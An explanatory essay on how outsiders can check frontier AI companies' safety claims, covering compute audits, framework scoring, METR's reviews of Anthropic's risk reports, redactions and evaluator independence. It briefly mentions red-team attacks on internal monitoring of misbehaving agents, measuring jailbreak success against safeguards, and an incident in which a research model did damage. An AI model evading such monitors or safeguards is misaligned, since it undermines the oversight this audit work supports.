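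The estimate assumes that companies and auditors put those additional measures in place and that the measures work against a company trying to defeat them. Nobody has yet tested the full system on a real developer. Dean and Larsen published the proposal quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they write that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

How much a 6% error matters depends on what it is a percentage of. Dean and Larsen consider capping capabilities work at 15% of a company's compute. If the error is 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reports 15% could be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows. If it is 6% of the reported figure, the company could be using about 16%. In either case, outsiders could still distinguish the 66% in Dean and Larsen's example from a drastic slowdown.

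### When the figure is right

Even if all of this works and an auditor can confirm a developer's training compute and allocation figures almost exactly, someone would still need a separate analysis to establish whether a rule based on those figures addresses the danger, as Baker and colleagues point out. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* says that rules between rival states will probably need more than verified totals such as a model's training FLOP or the split between training and inference.

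A perfect audit before the Hugging Face break-in would probably have found that OpenAI's research model and GPT-5.6 Sol were trained with similar amounts of compute, although the research model later did far more of the damage.

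## How can outsiders check a claim about a capability threshold?

Outsiders can compare a declared compute figure with chips, electricity and spending, but they can't directly measure whether a model can "significantly help" someone build a weapon. To check such a claim, they have to examine the wording of the threshold, the tests the company relied on and its interpretation of the results. They also have to assess whether the threshold is in the right place, since the company's verdict can be sound even if it isn't. Each of these four audits needs different evidence.

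| Audit | Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Is the framework well designed? | The published framework |
| Compliance | Did the company follow it? | Records of tests, decisions and dates |
| Evidence | Does the evidence support the verdict? | Test results, raw data and ideally the model |
| Validity | Does the threshold track harm? | Data on incidents, misuse and how well safeguards work |

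Most published work examines a policy's design, the company's compliance with it or the evidence behind the company's claims. A company could do well on all three and still have a threshold that is a poor measure of harm. For example, it might write a clear policy, follow it and prove that its model can't take over a corporate network, while criminals use the same model to commit ordinary fraud more cheaply.

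### Scoring the documents

The most detailed audit of the frameworks' design is SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a seven-step scale from 0% (the company doesn't mention it) to 100% (exemplary). A firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

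The four equally weighted groups of criteria cover how a company identifies dangers, how it sets limits and measures risk against them, what safeguards it uses, and who makes and checks the decisions. The table shows the five highest-scoring companies, including G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates.

| Group of criteria | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Meta | Google DeepMind | Median of all twelve | Best score on each criterion, combined |
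|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 17% | 23% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21% | 28% | 18% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Safeguards | 41% | 38% | 24% | 20% | 27% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 38% | 15% | 12% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 24% | 21% | 20% | 18% | 54% |

Stelling and colleagues chose a demanding standard, so low scores were to be expected from a young industry. The 54% in the last column is more informative. It is the score a company would get by copying the best existing practice on every criterion, and it is three times the median.

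Analysing and evaluating risks is the group closest to the question of whether thresholds track harm, and it has the lowest combined best score. It includes setting a risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept. Meta scored 22% on this, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and the other nine companies scored lower. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. Without that number, readers can't tell from the document whether OpenAI's capability thresholds are strict enough.

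The frameworks also contain few measurable standards for safeguards. No company scored above 10% for setting one, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous help.

The ranking depends on the weights. If risk analysis and evaluation counted for half the total and the other three groups shared the rest equally, OpenAI would lead with 31.5% and Anthropic would fall to 29.8%. Meta would also overtake G42. A reader who cares most about whether thresholds are well founded could reasonably prefer those weights.

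Scoring also takes judgment. One researcher first scored three of the groups and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. This makes the scores more consistent but doesn't show how closely a separate team would have agreed. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so a sceptic can check G42's.

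Stelling and colleagues note that the scores cover only what companies wrote. A company could score well for defining capability thresholds but set them so high that a dangerous model would fall below them. It could also promise an outside audit and then hire an auditor who lacks expertise or independence. Scores also go out of date quickly as companies revise their frameworks. Anthropic's score, the highest, is for its May 2025 policy, which the company rewrote nine months later.

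### Did the company keep its word?

Outsiders can see when a company breaks some of its promises. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Most promises concern internal work, such as when staff ran a test or who approved a decision, and outsiders need access to company records to check those.

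A compliance auditor first has to establish which version of a company's commitments applied. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes since the previous report to its thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The same model could comply with one version and breach another, so the auditor would need the date of each decision as well as the evidence behind it.

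Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, launched an institute called AVERI in January 2026 to promote this kind of checking. He and more than 30 other researchers published *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which sets out four "AI Assurance Levels". At Level 1, auditors spend a limited time examining particular systems. At Level 4, they verify continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. At every level, the audit should cover the whole organisation, including its internal use of AI, its security and how it makes safety decisions.

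The proposal recommends Level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI. According to Fortune (2026), this level resembles the limited-access outside testing that AI companies already use. Adopting only the baseline would therefore mostly turn a voluntary practice into a standard. The higher levels would change more, because a company could no longer decide what the auditor sees. The Decoder describes Level 4 as "treaty-grade", meaning that rival states could rely on it.

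Auditors also need funding. AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch and wanted $13 million for a staff of 14. Its donors include employees of leading AI companies. An auditing body that relied on such donations for long would have a conflict of interest, though the donations may also be a sign, as Brundage says, that insiders want more accountability.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, sees a smaller role for outsiders. It says third-party assessments can complement a company's internal safety processes but not replace them, which fairly describes what a few visiting experts can do in a few weeks. But all twelve companies SaferAI rated scored 0% on its criterion for promising not to interfere with external evaluators' findings, and without that promise even a complementary assessment is much less useful.

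#### Checking from the published report

Reporting standards make checking easier because experts can judge a test without entering the company. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, is a standard for describing tests of chemical and biological capability. It has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist before publishing, and outsiders can use it to grade the published report.

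McCaslin and colleagues wrote the standard because reports often gave too little information for outsiders to judge a test's quality. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to three companies' model reports from spring 2025. Those reports predate the standard, so the comparison is a baseline for later reports and doesn't show whether developers will follow the standard.

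Good reporting helps readers spot a weak test but doesn't make the test stronger. Even if a company described a saturated multiple-choice test in full detail, the test would still measure little.

### The right verdict for the wrong reasons

METR, the research organisation that surveyed the frameworks, has also done the most detailed public audits of evidence. In May 2026, it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

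Anthropic's case relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative answer.

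Suppose all 20 people in a sample of staff answer no to a survey question. The share of all staff who would answer yes could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If one of the 20 had left the question blank and would have said yes, the upper limit would rise to 22%. The difference is modest, but someone who saw only a summary reporting 20 negative answers could not tell that a blank had been counted as a no.

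METR also objected that Anthropic had focused on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research well before it replaced the researchers. This objection was to the argument itself, so better survey data would not have resolved it.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. But it agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. Some of this evidence appeared only after Anthropic had released the model. This later evidence shows that the release probably did little harm of this kind, but it could not have justified the decision to release. Anthropic will also lack post-release evidence when it decides whether to release a more capable model.

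The review also led Anthropic to plan changes to the public report, and METR wrote an updated review to cover them. METR saw material that the public had not, including five redacted passages, an internal review and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for faster research. An outside reviewer with this much access can correct a company's argument, though readers still have to trust the reviewer about the parts they can't see.

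### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had far more access for its November 2026 assessment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

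METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
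| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Most METR staff's judgment, using all the evidence | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends on whether progress has doubled, and the index can't establish whether it has. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. The lower figure for all developers can also be interpreted in more than one way. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier results might understate what its models could do, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

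Access clearly improved the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including the internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. The same article notes that these models don't fit the view, which the public record could support, that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. METR also learned when Anthropic's staff got access to unreleased models, so it could put those models on the same timeline as the public ones.

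Access also showed that Anthropic was less certain in private than in public. Brinsa reports that the public version of the August risk report described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR, which had calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Neither version was false, but a reader of the public one would have thought the threshold was further away.

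In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold is meant as an early warning. An outsider who knows only whether a model has crossed it therefore learns little about the current risk.

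#### What the public could not see

METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers move faster.

The redactions matter most for judging what caused the speedup. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI, a share that Tadepalli disputes. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for its conclusion about the cause are redacted. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the full version. She judged from the public text that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, a few days before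 the company disclosed this.

A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the complete report. On 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy justified not publishing the report, but not withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

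Byrne has the better argument. Anthropic worries that competitors would learn its methods, but a confidential copy need not reach them. Legislators may lack the expertise to judge the evidence, but they could appoint a second group of evaluators to read it and see whether that group reaches the same conclusions as METR. At present the public has METR's conclusions and Anthropic's broad agreement with them, and neither is a check on the other's interpretation.

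#### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has given METR.

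METR's published conclusions seem independent of Anthropic. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, and in November it criticised the wording of the company's public report. Gyges' point about authority is harder to answer, because it applies even if everyone at METR behaves well. Anthropic could turn down individual requests during the November assessment, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has some reason not to press every disagreement.

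The terms of access have differed a good deal between reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only the internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published for METR in October. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it made no redactions. METR saw much more for its November assessment, but Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and readers did not get that assessment in full.

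Anthropic's new terms for METR should improve outside checks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR and listed expertise and financial independence among the qualities the company looks for in evaluators. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, six METR researchers have company laptops and office space. Anthropic can't veto what they publish and can redact only narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. How much METR can publish could still depend on how broadly Anthropic interprets "model architecture".

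Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its examiners, Anthropic can choose who tests its models. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the company declined in September to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also allowed outside scrutiny, through pilot risk assessments with METR. A legal right of access would matter most for a company that declined to take part.

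### What an audit of validity would include

SaferAI's scores don't show whether models above a threshold cause more harm than models below it, and METR's reviews were not designed to. Finding out would take five kinds of work. Developers and evaluators have done parts of most of these, usually for other purposes.

#### Conditions fixed in advance

Before testing a model, the company would register the wording of the threshold, the result that counts as crossing it, the tests, the number of attempts, the token budget and the method of analysis. This is meant to stop the company from choosing the most convenient analysis afterwards, which is also why medical researchers register their trials.

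METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much room there is for choice. Suppose progress really has doubled, and a company can pick from five defensible analyses, each with a 30% chance of wrongly showing otherwise. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one gives the convenient answer would be:

1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup> ≈ 83%

Analyses of the same data tend to err together, so the real figure would be lower, but it would still be well above 30%.

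OpenAI already does part of this when it sets indicative scores for its biology tests. Anthropic gave up prespecified tests in 2024, partly because it feared they would miss new dangers, but a company that registers its tests could still add a better one later. It would report both results and explain which it trusts.

#### Different tests of the same ability

Two tests that measure the same ability in different ways should broadly agree, and each should agree less with tests of other abilities. Suppose that, across 20 models, scores on a written biology test correlate at 0.9 with scores on a written cybersecurity test, but at only 0.4 with how much the models help people in a laboratory. The biology test then mostly measures how well models answer written questions, and a threshold based on it would be a threshold for general ability.

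Cotra's calculation about AI research is an informal example of such a comparison. She reasons that doubling overall progress would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. She then assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally:

speed of algorithmic progress = labour<sup>½</sup> × compute<sup>½</sup>

If compute stayed the same, labour would have to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because new ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speedup at about 12 times.

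The close agreement between the two numbers is weak evidence. Staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Cotra's figure also depends on the assumed importance of labour. If the exponent on labour were 0.55, as in Tadepalli's calculation, the range of four to nine would become about 3.5 to 7.4. A proper comparison would use measures evaluators chose before knowing either result.

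#### Independent repetition

An outsider can recalculate a company's results, rerun the same test or design a new one. In the November assessment, METR mainly did the first, working from Anthropic's records and interviews. It neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. This approach can expose a bad analysis, but it can't reveal that Anthropic's staff failed to bring out a model's full capabilities.

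Outsiders can test public models more easily than internal ones. METR runs its own tests on public models, and the UK's AI Security Institute has also tested several models on simulated networks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), describes those capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". Outsiders can't test a company's claim about an internal model this way unless the company allows it.

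Evaluators should repeat the final judgment too, since company committees decide what the scores mean. Two panels could receive the same evidence, without the company's conclusion, and independently decide which models had crossed. Suppose each panel marks five of 20 models as having crossed, and they agree on 16 of the 20. That is 80% agreement, but panels that picked five models at random would agree on 62.5% on average. The usual correction for chance gives:

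(0.80 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.47

On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a score of 0.47 would mean that a model's status depended heavily on who sat on the panel. The METR team's judgment that progress had doubled was not unanimous, even though everyone on the team had seen the same evidence.

#### Forecasts scored against events

No company had published a probability that anyone could check against the incidents of 2026, but companies do make forecasts. The internal data Anthropic gave METR included predictions of a future model's results, according to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes.

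A company could commit to such a forecast before a model's release without revealing it to competitors. It would add random text to the file, so that nobody could guess the contents, and publish a hash of the result. After the release it would publish the file, and anyone could confirm that it matched the hash.

Forecasting capabilities is a first step in checking a threshold, but the forecasts can be badly wrong. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. A company could also predict its next model's benchmark scores perfectly and still have no idea how often people would misuse it. To test whether the threshold measures risk, the company would also have to forecast events, such as the number of serious intrusions under each release condition, separately for models above and below the threshold.

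#### Whether safeguards cut real access

A model that has crossed a threshold may add little harm if its safeguards work, so the audit has to measure what attackers can still obtain:

share of access that remains = success rate with safeguards ÷ success rate without

If testers get dangerous help on 80 of 100 tasks without safeguards and on 4 of 100 with them, the safeguards leave 5% of that help available. The result depends on how long the testers try. If a tester has a 4% chance of success each day and the days are independent, the chance of succeeding within 30 days is 1 − 0.96<sup>30</sup>, or about 71%. An auditor should report the testers' time, skill and budget along with the percentage.

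METR has tested Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents inside the company by attacking it. That system guards against misbehaving models, so the test can't show what a criminal could get from a model as a customer. In SaferAI's review, only OpenAI and G42 described any outside verification of safeguards against misuse, and both left it optional.

Restrictions on who can use a model need a separate test. In their cyber estimate, Anterola and colleagues assumed that limiting the model to vetted customers would leave attacks on large firms with 0.9% of their exposure. If that meant admitting at most 0.9% of criminal applicants, an auditor could confirm it with 95% confidence only by submitting 332 realistic false applications and having every one rejected. The auditor would also need the company's permission to lie to the staff who vet customers, who could not know when the test was taking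 place.
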